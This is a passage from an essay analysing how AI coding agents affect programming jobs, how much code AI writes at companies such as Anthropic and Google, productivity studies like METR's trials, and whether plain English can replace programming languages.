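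Much of the fall in the number of "computer programmers" is probably a change of job title. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Software Developers, Quality Assurance Analysts, and Testers*, a career guide updated in August 2026, describes developers as people who design software and then work with programmers, who write the code, though it adds that "some developers write code themselves". This resembles the 1950s division between programmers and coders, which historians can hardly find in the records, and it's no more realistic now. Most software developers write code, or direct an AI system that does. The forecast that programmers would disappear would seem nearly correct to someone who looked only at the "computer programmers" figure.

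The combined growth of the two occupations doesn't prove that *e* is greater than 1 either, because demand for software also rose for reasons unrelated to its price, such as the spread of the internet and smartphones.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics estimated from its survey of employers that there were 1,687,890 developers in May 2025, 2% more than a year before. Lemire (2026), in *The data does not show mass unemployment*, found that developers made up a larger share of the US population in 2025 than in 2021, and that their average salary had risen slightly, to about $148,000. This is good evidence that AI had not caused mass unemployment among developers by then, but the survey would be slow to reveal a sudden change because each estimate combines six rounds of employers' responses over three years (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Occupational Employment and Wages*, 2026). The May 2025 figures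 therefore depend partly on what some employers reported in November 2022, the month OpenAI released ChatGPT.

More recent evidence is worse for beginners. Tech Times UK's *Is the Entry-Level Tech Job Dying?* (October 2026) reported that US listings for software jobs had risen by 15%, led by senior and AI-related roles, while employment among young developers had fallen by 20%. Both can happen while total employment barely changes. If young people hold 10 of every 100 developer jobs and lose two, experienced developers need to gain only two to keep the total the same.

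In 2025, the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen also found from payroll records that employment of US developers aged 22 to 25 had fallen by nearly 20% from its peak in late 2022, while employment of older developers kept growing. AI would explain this well, because companies have traditionally given beginners the small, clearly specified tasks that coding agents do best.

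AI is unlikely to be the only cause. *As the coding boom fades, computer science grads focus on AI skills* (Hollingsworth and Forster, 2026) reported an unemployment rate of about 7.1% among recent computer science and computer engineering graduates, and attributed it partly to the huge number of students who enrolled during the boom. Job postings on Indeed peaked in early 2022, months before ChatGPT was released, so something else must have started the decline. Companies had hired heavily during the pandemic, and interest rates were rising.

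The bureau expects the number of software developers to grow by 10% between 2025 and 2035. Wagedex, a site that republishes the bureau's projections, lists a 7.3% fall in the number of computer programmers over the same period. I put little weight on either number.

 Ten-year projections lean heavily on past trends, and coding agents have existed for only a small part of the period those trends cover.

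### Is AI one more layer?

Many writers treat AI as the next step after assembly language and Fortran. *The Specification Paradox* (2026) groups generative AI with these earlier tools because it also reduces accidental complexity, but argues that understanding the problem, choosing an architecture and checking the result still depend largely on people. De La Cruz (2026), in *From Code-Centric to Intent-Centric Software Engineering*, likewise expects engineers to write fewer first drafts and spend more time specifying what they want, supervising agents and checking their work. De La Cruz analysed research papers and public statements by prominent people in AI and software, so the study is better evidence of what experts believe than of what AI can do.

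The comparison with a compiler fails when a request leaves part of the program's meaning open. A compiler translates code whose meaning is already defined, so it can't choose to score absent pupils as zero. A language model asked for "the class average" has to make that choice or prompt the user to clarify, and the program it writes may correctly implement an interpretation the user didn't intend.

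This problem would remain even if a model always gave the same answer to the same request, although people sometimes attribute it to randomness. The model would still have to interpret the request, and a small change in wording could still lead to a different interpretation. If it misread the teacher's request, the teacher would get the wrong average every time instead of some of the time.

Moving to a higher level affects what programmers have to keep and check. They rarely read a compiler's output, and they can throw it away because the compiler will produce an equivalent program from the same source code. If they throw away code that a model wrote from a short English request, they also lose every decision the model made that the request didn't specify. That is a good reason to keep the code or record the decisions elsewhere.

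A language model can also do things that no compiler could, such as ask the teacher about absent pupils, suggest a design, find the cause of a bug, or explain a program whose authors have retired. Some of this work is essential in Brooks's sense. He thought the hardest part of making software was deciding what to build, because clients usually don't know what they want until they have tried a version of it. He therefore recommended rapid prototyping as a way to attack the essential difficulty. Coding agents make prototypes much cheaper, so Brooks's argument gives a reason to expect more from these agents than from earlier tools.

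Moving to a higher level could save much more time if it speeds up design and testing as well as coding. Suppose a 100-hour project consists of 40 hours deciding what to build and designing it, 30 coding, and 30 testing and debugging. A tool that only makes coding ten times faster cuts the total to 73 hours, making the project about 1.4 times faster. If the tool also makes testing and debugging three times faster and halves the time for decisions and design, the total falls to 33 hours, about three times faster than before. Even if coding, testing and debugging became instant, the remaining 20 hours of decisions and design would limit the speedup to fivefold.

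Bun's translation had almost no such remainder. If Sumner was right that three engineers would have needed a year, one engineer with Claude used about 1/65 of the human labour. By the formula, Claude must have been able to speed up at least 98% of the original work. This is plausible for a translation, which starts from a working program.

Some of Brooks's arguments about particular technologies no longer hold. He accepted that computers could generate programs from problem statements in narrow fields such as sorting, where a few numbers describe the problem and experts know which method to use. He found it "hard even to imagine" how this could extend to ordinary software, but language models have now done it. He also doubted that proving programs correct would save labour, because the proofs took so much work, but AI systems now write such proofs. His other objection to proofs still holds,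 because even a perfect proof shows only that a program meets its specification, which may be wrong.

*Agentic Software* (2026) defends Brooks with a more mathematical argument. If any two parts of a program may or may not interact, five parts can be connected in 1,024 patterns and ten parts in about 35 trillion, while people's ability to reason about those patterns stays roughly constant. Real programs are far more orderly because programmers deliberately restrict which parts can affect each other. If the limit is how much a person can keep in mind, an AI system that can examine more of a program at once might raise it.

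Brooks's defenders are right that better tools don't remove the essential difficulties. A payroll program has to follow the tax code no matter who writes it. But an essential difficulty isn't necessarily one that only people can handle, and a model can read the tax code too. This distinction hardly mattered in 1986, because no tool could do much of the essential work.

Even when a person has to make a decision, that person may not need to be a programmer. A teacher can decide how to count absent pupils without knowing what a loop is. But the staff at Irving Trust, who built their own system, might have avoided some of its database problems if someone experienced with large systems had warned them. Whether companies still need programmers for such decisions depends largely on whether AI systems can give that warning reliably and explain it well enough for people like the bank's staff to act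 on it.

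## How much code do people still write by hand?

AI systems have taken over writing code faster than any other part of programming. At the leading AI companies, people probably write very little code by hand now. People elsewhere write more, though nobody has measured how much across the whole industry. Dario Amodei's March 2025 forecast is a good test of how fast this happened, because it had short deadlines and Anthropic later published figures to check it against.

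In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025), Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90% of the code in three to six months and might be writing practically all of it within a year. Programmers would still have to specify what they wanted, make the overall design decisions, fit the new code to existing code and judge whether the design was secure. He expected AI to make programmers more productive while that work remained, but he thought AI would eventually take over these "little islands" too and make programmers unnecessary, though he did not say when.

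Arvind Krishna, IBM's chief executive, disagreed the next day, saying he expected AI to write 20–30% of code (Fore, 2025, *Tech leaders at Anthropic, IBM, and Meta warn that AI is coming*). AI was already writing more than 25% of Google's new code, so Krishna was in effect predicting that AI's share would barely rise at the leading companies.

### Amodei's forecast at his own company

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, checked the forecast in October 2025, seven months after Amodei made it. Amodei had not said whose code he meant, so Greenblatt chose the reading most favorable to him and looked only at Anthropic. In Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, he estimated that AI wrote about 50% of the lines merged into the company's shared code, though a minority of teams had reached 90%. Including all code that was at all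 useful, such as scripts run once and thrown away, would bring the company-wide share closer to 90% than 50%. Greenblatt based his estimate on public statements and private conversations with employees rather than a count of lines.

Amodei had meanwhile told Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic. When Benioff asked whether AI was writing 90% of all the company's code, Amodei said it was on many teams, but not uniformly. Many journalists reported only the first statement. Greenblatt thought Anthropic should publish the number in an official document and explain how it counted.

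The company's later figures were higher and somewhat better defined. In January 2026, an Anthropic spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that AI wrote 70% to 90% of the code company-wide. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* put Claude's share at more than 80% of the lines merged in May 2026, up from the low single digits before the company launched its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. This count is conservative, according to a footnote, because Anthropic's system for attributing lines misses some of Claude's work and the remaining lines include files that other software generated.

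In November 2026 Anthropic updated the prospectus for its planned sale of shares, the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). According to Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026), the new version states that Claude made more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September. Anthropic benefits from a high figure because it sells a coding agent, but it also risks being sued if it misleads investors in a prospectus, so this figure deserves more trust than a remark in an interview.

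At Anthropic, the 90% forecast came true at most a year after Amodei's six-month deadline, and possibly earlier, because the May count was conservative. Greenblatt's estimate of nine to fifteen months from the original prediction was closer. For the industry as a whole, Amodei's forecast was wrong. Google reached 75% in April 2026, thirteen months after he made it. Krishna's 20–30% was a better description of most large companies in 2025, but it soon proved too low as an upper limit, because Google's share had risen to 50% by that autumn.

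### Writing less, or adding more?

People don't necessarily write less code when AI writes a large share of it. *When AI builds itself* also reported that the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. At that rate, an engineer who merged 100 lines a day in 2024 would merge 800 in 2026. If Claude wrote 80% of those, the remaining 160 would still be more than the engineer's entire daily output in 2024.

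By the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers were merging on average more than 45 times as much code as in 2024, Europa Press reported. At that rate, an engineer who used to merge 100 lines a day would now merge 4,500, and the 10% not attributed to Claude would be 450 lines. The engineers are very unlikely to be typing over four times as much as they used to. Most of that 10% is probably automatically generated files and work by Claude that the company failed to attribute, which would put Claude's true share well above 90%.

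But a high share for Claude doesn't prove that people write less code by hand. If that engineer still typed 100 lines every day and Claude added the other 4,400, Claude's share would be 98%, although the engineer was writing as much as ever. Individual accounts are better evidence that people have stopped. Boris Cherny, who leads work on Claude Code, told Fortune that AI writes all of his code, and another Anthropic employee had gone about five months without writing any. Both are probably among the company's keenest users of AI.

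John Gruber had planned to make fun of Amodei's forecast on its first anniversary, but in *Claim Chowder* (2026), on his technology blog Daring Fireball, he judged it roughly right, though too simple. He guessed that people might be writing about as many lines as a year earlier, while AI added ten times as many, much of it for apps and services that nobody would otherwise have built. He had no data, but activity on GitHub, where most of the world's programmers store and share code, supports his guess. GitHub received about one billion commits, or saved sets of changes, in all of 2025. By mid-2026, according to Anthropic, it was receiving 275 million a week, a rate of about 14 billion a year. If AI had only replaced typing that people would have done anyway, the total would have stayed about the same. Some of the rise may come from agents saving their work more often than people do.

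### Three ways to count the same day's work

Figures from outside Anthropic vary widely, mostly because they count different things.

| Whose code | What counts as AI's share | Period | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google | New code that AI generated and engineers approved | April 2026 | 75% |
| Professionals who used AI at work, surveyed by Sonar | Code that AI "generated or significantly assisted" | 2025 | 42% on average |
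| Larger US companies already using AI, surveyed for New Relic | Code that AI generated or significantly refactored | 2026 | 51–75%, according to two-thirds of managers |
| Microsoft | Code that AI generated | April 2025 | About 30% |
| US programmers on GitHub | Python functions that AI appears to have written | Published January 2026 | About 29% |

The first three rows come from EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026), and the last two from Fortune.

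A programmer could honestly give several of these answers about the same day's work. Say an agent writes a 400-line script to search some logs, which the programmer runs once and deletes. The agent then writes 100 lines for a new feature. The programmer removes 40 of them, types 20 new ones, and merges the resulting 80 lines. AI wrote 500 of the day's 520 lines, or 96%, and 60 of the 80 merged lines, or 75%. It also significantly assisted with 100% of the merged code, since it produced the first draft of the whole feature.

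Surveys also give every person equal weight, while companies count lines. If one developer contributes 100 lines, 10% of them from AI, and another contributes 900, 90% of them from AI, the average of their survey answers is 50%, but AI wrote 820 of the 1,000 lines, or 82%. Heavy users of coding agents tend to produce a lot of code, so AI's share of all the lines Sonar's respondents contributed could be much higher than the 42% Sonar reported. But Sonar, which sells tools for checking code, surveyed only people who had used AI at work in the past year, and this pushes its figure up.

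The figure for Python functions comes from code on GitHub rather than a survey. Simone Daniotti and colleagues trained a program to recognise the style of AI-written functions, so the figure depends on how well the program can tell AI-written code from human-written code. The study appeared in *Science* in January 2026 but covered code only up to the end of 2024, before coding agents were in wide use, so the figure is already out of date.

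Surveys of how many developers use AI don't measure how much code they still write by hand. JetBrains, which makes programming tools, found in *The State of Developer Ecosystem 2025* that 85% of about 24,500 developers regularly used AI for coding and related work. Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, found in the same year that 51% of professional developers used it daily, a group that would include someone who asks a chatbot one question each morning and types everything else.

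All the 2025 figures are probably too low for late 2026. Anthropic found that the share of GitHub projects showing coding-agent activity has more than doubled since late 2025. Sonar's respondents expected AI to generate or significantly assist 55% of their code in 2026 and 65% in 2027. Those expectations may also be too low, since Google's share rose by 25 percentage points in about half a year.

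### Why a share of lines is not a productivity gain

AI writing 90% of the code would make programmers ten times as productive only if they did nothing except write code, checking AI's code took no time, and every line were worth as much as before.

If a programmer works 40 hours a week and spends 12 of them writing code, an agent that writes 90% of the code saves 10.8 hours. If the programmer then spends four hours giving the agent instructions and reading its output, the week's work takes 33.2 hours, which is about 1.2 times as fast. Anthropic's engineers have found that they can't review code as fast as Claude writes it, so four hours may be too low.

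Greenblatt guessed that even if AI wrote 90% of Anthropic's code, engineers would be less than twice as productive, because AI makes it easy to produce a lot of code of very low value. A reader objected that merged code has passed review, so this could only be true if the quality of Anthropic's code had fallen a long way. But good code can still be unimportant. If an agent builds a tidy web page for viewing the results of an experiment, a reviewer has no reason to reject it, even though the engineer might previously have read the numbers in a text file and lost very little.

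Counting lines can also understate what AI contributes. Anthropic described a routine upgrade that began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the system with little explanation, and in about two hours Claude traced the crashes to one obscure debugging setting. The company thought this would normally take a person two to three days, but the fix may have added only one line of code or none.

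Anthropic warned that the eightfold rise in merged lines almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity. When it polled 130 research staff in March 2026, the median answer was that they produced about four times as much with its Mythos Preview model as they would have without AI, and the company suspected that this was also too high. In September 2026 it estimated that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development work (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). Claude wrote more than 90% of the code that month. This gap is consistent with people still choosing most of the projects while the AI writes most of the code.

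### What happened when METR timed developers

The best way to measure how AI affects productivity is to time people doing similar work with and without it. METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do, did this in the first half of 2025 with 16 experienced developers working on large, mature open-source projects that most of them had known for years. The developers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs and adding features, which took about two hours on average. For each task, METR decided at random whether the developer could use AI. Random assignment matters because developers who choose for themselves may use AI mostly on easy tasks, which would make AI look better than it is.

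In a study by METR, developers took 19% longer to finish tasks when they were allowed to use AI. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterward they still believed it had saved them 20%. Most of them used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI. They spent time writing prompts, waiting for answers and checking suggestions, more than half of which they rejected. They also knew their projects well, so they had less to gain from help than a newcomer would.

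This trial is now mainly of historical interest, since the tools are nearly two years old and it included only 16 developers. But the developers misjudged AI's effect on their own speed by a factor of about 1.5, which is still a good reason to be wary of polls like Anthropic's.

METR started a larger trial in August 2025, and the results it published in February 2026 suggested that AI now sped developers up. Developers returning from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time when they could use AI, and new recruits took 4% less, but both estimates were uncertain enough to be consistent with no effect. METR thought the true gain was probably bigger, because by then many developers were keeping tasks out of the trial that they refused to do without AI.

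Withholding the tasks that AI speeds up can hide most of its effect. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours by hand. AI halves the time for five of them and makes no difference to the others, so it saves 25 hours out of 100. If the developer withholds four of the five tasks that AI helps with, METR measures only six tasks, and AI saves 5 hours out of 60, or about 8%. EconoTimes noted another problem: developers who ran several agents at once could not reliably record how long each task took. By early 2026, AI had become so useful that it was hard to find developers willing to work without it for comparison.

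METR's next major study looked at a company's results instead of individual tasks. For 11 weeks between August and October 2026, a small team reviewed internal data at Anthropic and interviewed about 15 employees. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, the team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to help from AI. The estimated acceleration ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and was 1.4 times when METR included other companies' models. Readers can't check much of the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the team found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

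METR's estimate of a twofold acceleration is far below the 45-fold rise in lines of code, but the two numbers measure different things. An engineer who writes the code for an experiment in a tenth of the time may still wait just as long for the computers to run it. METR's estimate is much more useful for judging what the code achieved.

### Two large rewrites

AI's advantage over hand coding has been clearest in translating working programs into another language. One example is the translation of Bun from Zig to Rust, described earlier. Engineer's Codex reported in "The Codebase Rewrite is Back" (November 2026) that GitHub did something similar with the software that runs its Copilot coding agent.

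| | Bun | GitHub's Copilot agent software |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Size | About 535,000 lines of Zig before the rewrite | More than 800,000 lines of Rust after it |
| Time | 11 days | About three and a half months |
| AI bill | About $165,000 at list prices | About $120,000 |
| Human role | One engineer supervised Claude | One engineer drove most of the work, backed by a team |
| Estimate without AI | Three engineers for a year | A whole team for one or two years |

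The AI translation cost about 31 cents per line of the old program at Bun and about 15 cents per line of the new one at GitHub, not counting the engineers' pay. A programmer who earns $148,000 a year, the average for US developers in 2025, costs about $590 per working day in salary alone. At 31 cents a line, that would buy about 1,900 lines of AI translation, far more than a person could carefully translate and test in a day.

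Both estimates of the time needed without AI came from people who did the work, and METR's first trial showed that such people can be badly wrong. But the estimated savings are much larger than the errors in that trial. Sumner's guess about Bun implied a 65-fold saving in labour. If his guess was too high by a factor of 7.5, which is five times the developers' error in METR's trial, the saving would still be more than eightfold.

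Large rewrites also distort the share of code that AI writes. Ten programmers who each write 50 lines a day by hand produce 125,000 lines in a year of 250 working days. If they also use AI for one translation the size of Bun, AI will have written 81% of their code that year, even though they wrote every new feature by hand.

### Why translating is easier than deciding what to build

A working program contains thousands of decisions that somebody once had to make. An agent translating a program that averages a class's marks doesn't need to be told how the school treats absent pupils, because it can run the old and new versions on the same marks and compare the results. If the old one gives 62 and the new one gives 58, the new one is wrong, perhaps because it counts an absent pupil as zero. The agent can correct the code and compare again, thousands of times if necessary.

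The work also divides easily. Dozens of copies of Claude could translate different files of Bun at the same time, because the old program already defined how the parts fit together. In a new project, two agents working separately may make incompatible assumptions about a part that neither has written yet.

This method has limits even for translations. Tests check only the cases somebody thought of, and Bun's million or so checks missed at least 19 faults. Comparing the two versions also can't reveal a mistake they share. If the old program has treated absent pupils wrongly for ten years, a perfect translation will do the same.

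When people want something new, they have no old version to compare it with. Suppose a school asks for a program that warns teachers when a pupil is falling behind. An agent can build one quickly and confirm that it runs. But somebody has to decide whether a pupil whose marks drop from 90 to 75 is falling behind, and whether it is worse to miss a struggling pupil or to worry the parents of one who is doing fine. However quickly the program is written, the school may not know what it prefers until teachers have used it for a term.

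Anthropic's experiments show a similar difference between reaching a fixed goal and choosing what to do. In one test, the company gives Claude code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. In April 2026, Mythos Preview made the code about 52 times faster on average. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it four times faster.

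Anthropic also tested Mythos Preview's judgement, using 129 moments at which one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn while working with Claude on an open-ended problem. It showed the model the work up to that point and asked what to do next. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, preferred the model's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64% of the time. At 127 other moments, where the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. If researchers choose badly at one moment in four, the model's suggestion would be better about 31% of the time at those rates. The model would then be useful as a second opinion, but a researcher who always followed its suggestions would usually take a worse next step.

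## Could ordinary language replace programming languages?

When an agent writes most of the code, people mainly write requests in English or another everyday language. In January 2023 Andrej Karpathy, a researcher who had led Tesla's work on AI, posted on Twitter that "the hottest new programming language is English". Karpathy (2025), in *Software Is Changing (Again)*, explained that a prompt is a program for the language model. To sort product reviews into favourable and unfavourable ones, for instance, a programmer can write rules in Python, train a neural network on examples, or ask a language model in English. Karpathy advised people entering the industry to become fluent in all three approaches because each has advantages, so he was not predicting that English would replace Python.

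Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, went further at London Tech Week in June 2025. He said that the new programming language "is called 'human'" and that you program a computer by asking it nicely. He added that few people know C++ or Python, but everybody knows "human" (Entrepreneur's *Nvidia’s CEO Says It No Longer Matters If You Never Learned*). Nvidia sells chips that run AI models, so Huang benefits if people believe this, but some academics agree with much of it. Schmidt and Runfola (2025), in *Liberating Logic in the Age of AI*, wrote that anyone who can put a problem into words can potentially use a computer to solve it. A biologist, for example, could get a simulation without writing any Python. They still thought students should learn to code, at least for now.

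COBOL's designers borrowed English words but gave each statement a defined meaning. The new forecast is that people can program in ordinary English and have a language model interpret it.

### What one sentence leaves open

Suppose a shop manager asks an agent to "remove duplicate customers and keep the latest record". The customer file contains these four records:

| ID | Name | Email | Phone | Last edited |
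| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Ann Lee | ann@example.com | 555-0101 | 3 March |
| 2 | Ann Lee | ANN@example.com | | 9 June |
| 3 | Bo Cruz | | 555-0142 | 2 May |
| 4 | Dee Shah | | 555-0177 | 8 May |

Most people would see three customers here. A program that compares email addresses exactly will count Ann twice because the capital letters differ. If it treats blank addresses as equal, it will treat Bo and Dee as the same person and delete Bo's record. If it just keeps Ann's newer record, it will lose her phone number. The manager also hasn't explained whether "latest" means the record created most recently, the one edited most recently or the one with the most recent order. "Remove" could mean deleting records permanently or only leaving them off a mailing list.

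*ClarEval* (2026), a test of how coding agents handle unclear requests, makes clear programming problems ambiguous by leaving out the goal, removing a constraint or replacing an exact term with a vague one. The manager's request has a clear enough goal, but it lacks a constraint about blank addresses and uses the vague term "latest".

The manager could settle most of this in prose:

> Records belong to the same customer if their email addresses match, ignoring capitals and surrounding spaces. A record without an email address is never a duplicate. Keep the record edited most recently, or the one with the higher ID if two tie. If it has no phone number, copy the most recent one from the records being removed.

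This takes 58 words instead of eight. The manager could instead list the records that should remain: Ann's June record with her old phone number added, Bo's, and Dee's. This list is easy to check, and a programmer or an agent can turn it into an automatic test. But a program that matched customers by name would also pass the test, and might later merge two different people called Ann Lee. The manager could rule this out with a second example, but another misunderstanding might require a third example.

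In Python, the same rules look like this:

```python
kept = {}
for c in sorted(customers, key=lambda c: (c.edited, c.id)):
    who = c.email.strip().lower() or c.id
    if who in kept and not c.phone:
        c.phone = kept[who].phone
    kept[who] = c
```

The loop goes through the records from oldest to newest, and each record replaces any earlier one with the same address. If the address is blank, the program uses the record's unique ID instead. The code is about half as long as the prose. If some records have no edit date, which the prose doesn't cover, the code exposes the gap because Python can't sort a missing date against a real one and stops with an error. An agent following the prose might pick an order without reporting the problem.

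But the manager probably can't read the Python, and so can't tell whether these are the right rules. None of the three versions covers what should happen to the orders attached to Ann's old record.

### Could the model ask, as a colleague would?

The best argument for English is that the manager shouldn't have to write any of this. A capable model can handle the eight-word request as a good colleague would. The colleague would look at the file, notice the blank addresses and ask about them, but would know without asking that capital letters rarely matter in email addresses.

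Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Clar*, measured how much asking helps. They built 100 tasks from real jobs on the freelancing site Upwork, each of which had paid at least $4,000. The agent received an incomplete request and could question a client, played by another AI model that had the full requirements. It then built the software without further help, and passed only if the software passed every test. Li and colleagues ran two of their nine models under three conditions:

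| What the agent had | GPT-5.6 Luna | GLM-5.3 Flash |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The incomplete request only | 6% passed | 5% passed |
| The request and answers to its questions | 49% | 39% |
| The complete requirements | 75% | 71% |

Asking questions closed 62% of the gap between GPT-5.6 Luna's performance with the incomplete request and its performance with the complete requirements. For GLM-5.3 Flash, it closed about half of the gap. GPT-6 Astra, the best of the nine models, passed 67% of the tasks after asking questions.

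The scores of 5% and 6% probably understate how well guessing works, because the tests required particular commands and output formats, and a real client might have accepted others. But the experiment was easier than real work in other ways. The simulated client had exact requirements from the start, unlike the staff at Irving Trust, and another model checked its replies.

Agents also have to notice that there is something to ask. Fang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CONTRA*, gave models short programming problems with known gaps and allowed up to five questions on each. When they prompted GPT-5.5 to ask a question or write the program, it asked about only 15% of the gaps. They raised this to 37% with a method that checks whether the answer to a question would change the program's results. For the manager's request, one possible question is whether capital letters matter. The model writes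 three programs that assume they do and three that assume they don't, and runs all six on the same customer files. The question passes the check if at least two programs in each group agree with each other and the two groups' results differ.

About half of the questions GPT-5.5 asked with this method still didn't match a known gap, so users would have to answer some needless questions to get the extra coverage. Fang and colleagues ran the models at a low reasoning setting, and models that reason for longer may find more gaps. However good the questions are, someone at the shop still has to decide what to do with Ann's old orders.

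### Dijkstra's case for formal notation

The Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra thought it was a mistake to see formal notation as a burden. In *On the foolishness of "natural language programming"* (1978), he argued that the few simple rules a formal text has to obey prevent all sorts of nonsense that people can hardly avoid in their native languages. He thought ordinary language felt natural because people could easily use it to make statements "the nonsense of which is not obvious".

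Suppose page 2 of the shop's rules requires every customer to have a different email address, and page 9 allows members of a family to share one. Both rules sound reasonable, and a reader could easily miss the conflict. If a programmer sets the database to require unique email addresses, it will reject the second member of the first family that tries to share an address.

Dijkstra also doubted that English would save people work. He argued that communicating across an interface takes work, so changing the interface can leave both the person and the machine with more to do. His evidence came from the history of mathematics, which he thought had stalled while people wrote it in words and advanced once Vieta, Descartes and others introduced symbols. He wrote that schoolchildren could learn to do with those symbols what had once taken genius.

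Some of Dijkstra's argument now looks wrong. He suspected that machines programmed in native languages would be as difficult to use as to make. They were difficult to make, but millions of people now find them easy to use, at least for small jobs. A model can also object to an instruction that makes no sense, which the "faithful slave" of Dijkstra's essay could not do. If the manager gave a good model both rules about email addresses, it would probably notice the conflict, though the database is more reliable because it enforces its rule every time.

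Adam Burke's *A Literate Programming Environment for Human and Machine Agents* (2026) describes using a coding agent to reproduce the astronomical calculations that date a poem attributed to Sappho. The agent noticed almost immediately that the data types in Burke's example code were inconsistent, and asked how to resolve it. But it copied misspelled names from his prose and accepted a questionable assumption about the direction of a mountain from Mytilene. This is only one small project, but it fits Dijkstra's argument well because the agent caught the mistake in the formal part and missed the ones in the prose.

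In an earlier note, Dijkstra had warned about familiar wording. He thought someone who understood the problem but not programming would probably approve a program as soon as he recognised the problem in it. A manager who reads "keep the latest record" in a specification may do the same. A better model won't necessarily prevent this mistake, because the reader makes it, but the model can help by showing the manager what would happen to Ann, Bo and Dee.

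### When prose costs more than code

Wagner, Rosensweig and Abend (2026), in *Position: Natural Language Should Not Fully Replace Formal Languages*, tried to work out mathematically when each kind of language is cheaper. They started with what they called a ladder of specification, which ranks descriptions by how much they leave out:

- Overspecification gives more detail than necessary, as in "a cat, not a dog".
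- Full specification gives every relevant detail, as code does.
- Pragmatic underspecification leaves out things the speaker cares about and expects the listener to infer. The manager didn't mention Ann's phone number but would be annoyed to lose it.
- Indifferent underspecification leaves out things the speaker doesn't care about, such as the order of the remaining records.

Requests in English are short because speakers can leave out so much detail, which is safe only when they don't care about those details. Wagner and colleagues' category of pragmatic underspecification also includes preferences that people discover only when they see a result. A model can't infer those preferences from the request alone.

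They then compared the lengths of descriptions in bits, where one bit settles a choice between two equally likely options. Their formula has four quantities:

- *H* is the number of bits needed to pick out one exact program from all the possible ones.
- *R* is the extra length that the programming language adds through repetition.
- *σ* is how many bits the job actually requires someone to settle.
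- *Δ*, the translation gap, is the extra cost of describing programs in a language that people also use for weather, food and everything else.

Code costs H + R however fussy the job is, because it always specifies everything. Prose costs at least σ + Δ. Code is therefore at least as short as prose once σ reaches

σ* = H + R − Δ

Suppose H is 100 bits, R is 10 and Δ is 30. Code then takes 110 bits, and the crossover is at 80. If the job needs only 20 bits settled, a prose description could be as short as 50 bits. If it needs 90 bits settled, prose takes at least 120, so code is shorter. The customer example follows the same pattern. The original request has about 50 characters, the Python about 175 and the detailed prose about 330.

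Most of their evidence comes from pictures. They calculated that it could take about 300,000 characters, roughly the length of a novel, to specify one exact 250-by-250-pixel image. That figure allows for every possible image, including random noise, so a picture that somebody wants would need fewer. They also cited a study of people using the image generator Midjourney, whose prompts grew longer as they kept trying and came to include words such as "4k" that the system responded to. For code, they relied on other researchers' findings, including METR's now outdated first trial. Nobody has measured where the crossover lies for ordinary programs.

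In some cases there may be no crossover. If R were 50 bits in the example instead of 10, the crossover would be at 120 bits, but no job can need more than 100. Prose could then be shorter even for a completely specified program. Wagner and colleagues expected formal languages to be more economical than this, but they relied on intuition and acknowledged that some formal languages contain more repetition than English.

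They also argued that the translation gap would persist however good models became. But shared context can make it much smaller. "Remove duplicates the way we did for suppliers" is a short instruction, and it is precise if the model can read the supplier program. As models get access to more of a company's code and documents, people should be able to use prose for more demanding jobs.

Length is also a poor measure of effort for people who can't program, since learning Python would take the shop manager far longer than writing 58 words. Wagner and colleagues accepted that this raises the crossover, and recommended using prose for the parts of a job where details can be left out and formal notation for the rest.

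### Keeping the specification and regenerating the code

If English replaced programming languages completely, people would keep the English and could throw away the code. In 2025, Böckeler found one tool, Tessl, exploring this "spec-as-source" method. Two better-known products, GitHub's Spec Kit and Amazon's Kiro, take people through a specification, a technical plan and a list of tasks before an agent writes the code, but still let them edit the code afterwards.

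Piskala used the request "Add photo sharing to my app" to show why a specification helps. A model given only this request has to guess the file formats, size limits and permissions. Piskala's improved version allows JPEG and PNG photos of up to 10 megabytes, specifies how to store and resize them, and lets only the uploader delete a photo. Piskala thought this was enough for the AI to produce what the developer intended. But it leaves out who can see the photos, which is arguably the most important decision in a photo-sharing feature.

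The more detail a team adds to a specification, the closer it gets to a program in length and difficulty. Writing a specification still helps. Piskala cited studies in which human-refined specifications cut errors in generated code by up to 50%.

Teams that maintain both a specification and code have to keep them consistent, but according to *The Spec Growth Engine* (2026), developers usually put off updating the specification and never get round to it. Suppose a shop starts treating customer records with the same phone number as duplicates, and a programmer changes the code but not the specification. The tests can all pass even though the two disagree, and an agent that later uses the old specification to build a loyalty scheme may give one customer two accounts. Outdated documents are an old problem, but an agent that produces several hundred lines a minute can write a lot of code based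 on an outdated specification before anybody notices.

Piskala recommended turning the specification into tests, so that a test fails when the code doesn't match the specification. Tools such as Cucumber let people write such tests in restricted English, such as "Given an empty cart, when I add an item, then the cart should contain one item." These tests check only the cases that somebody writes down.

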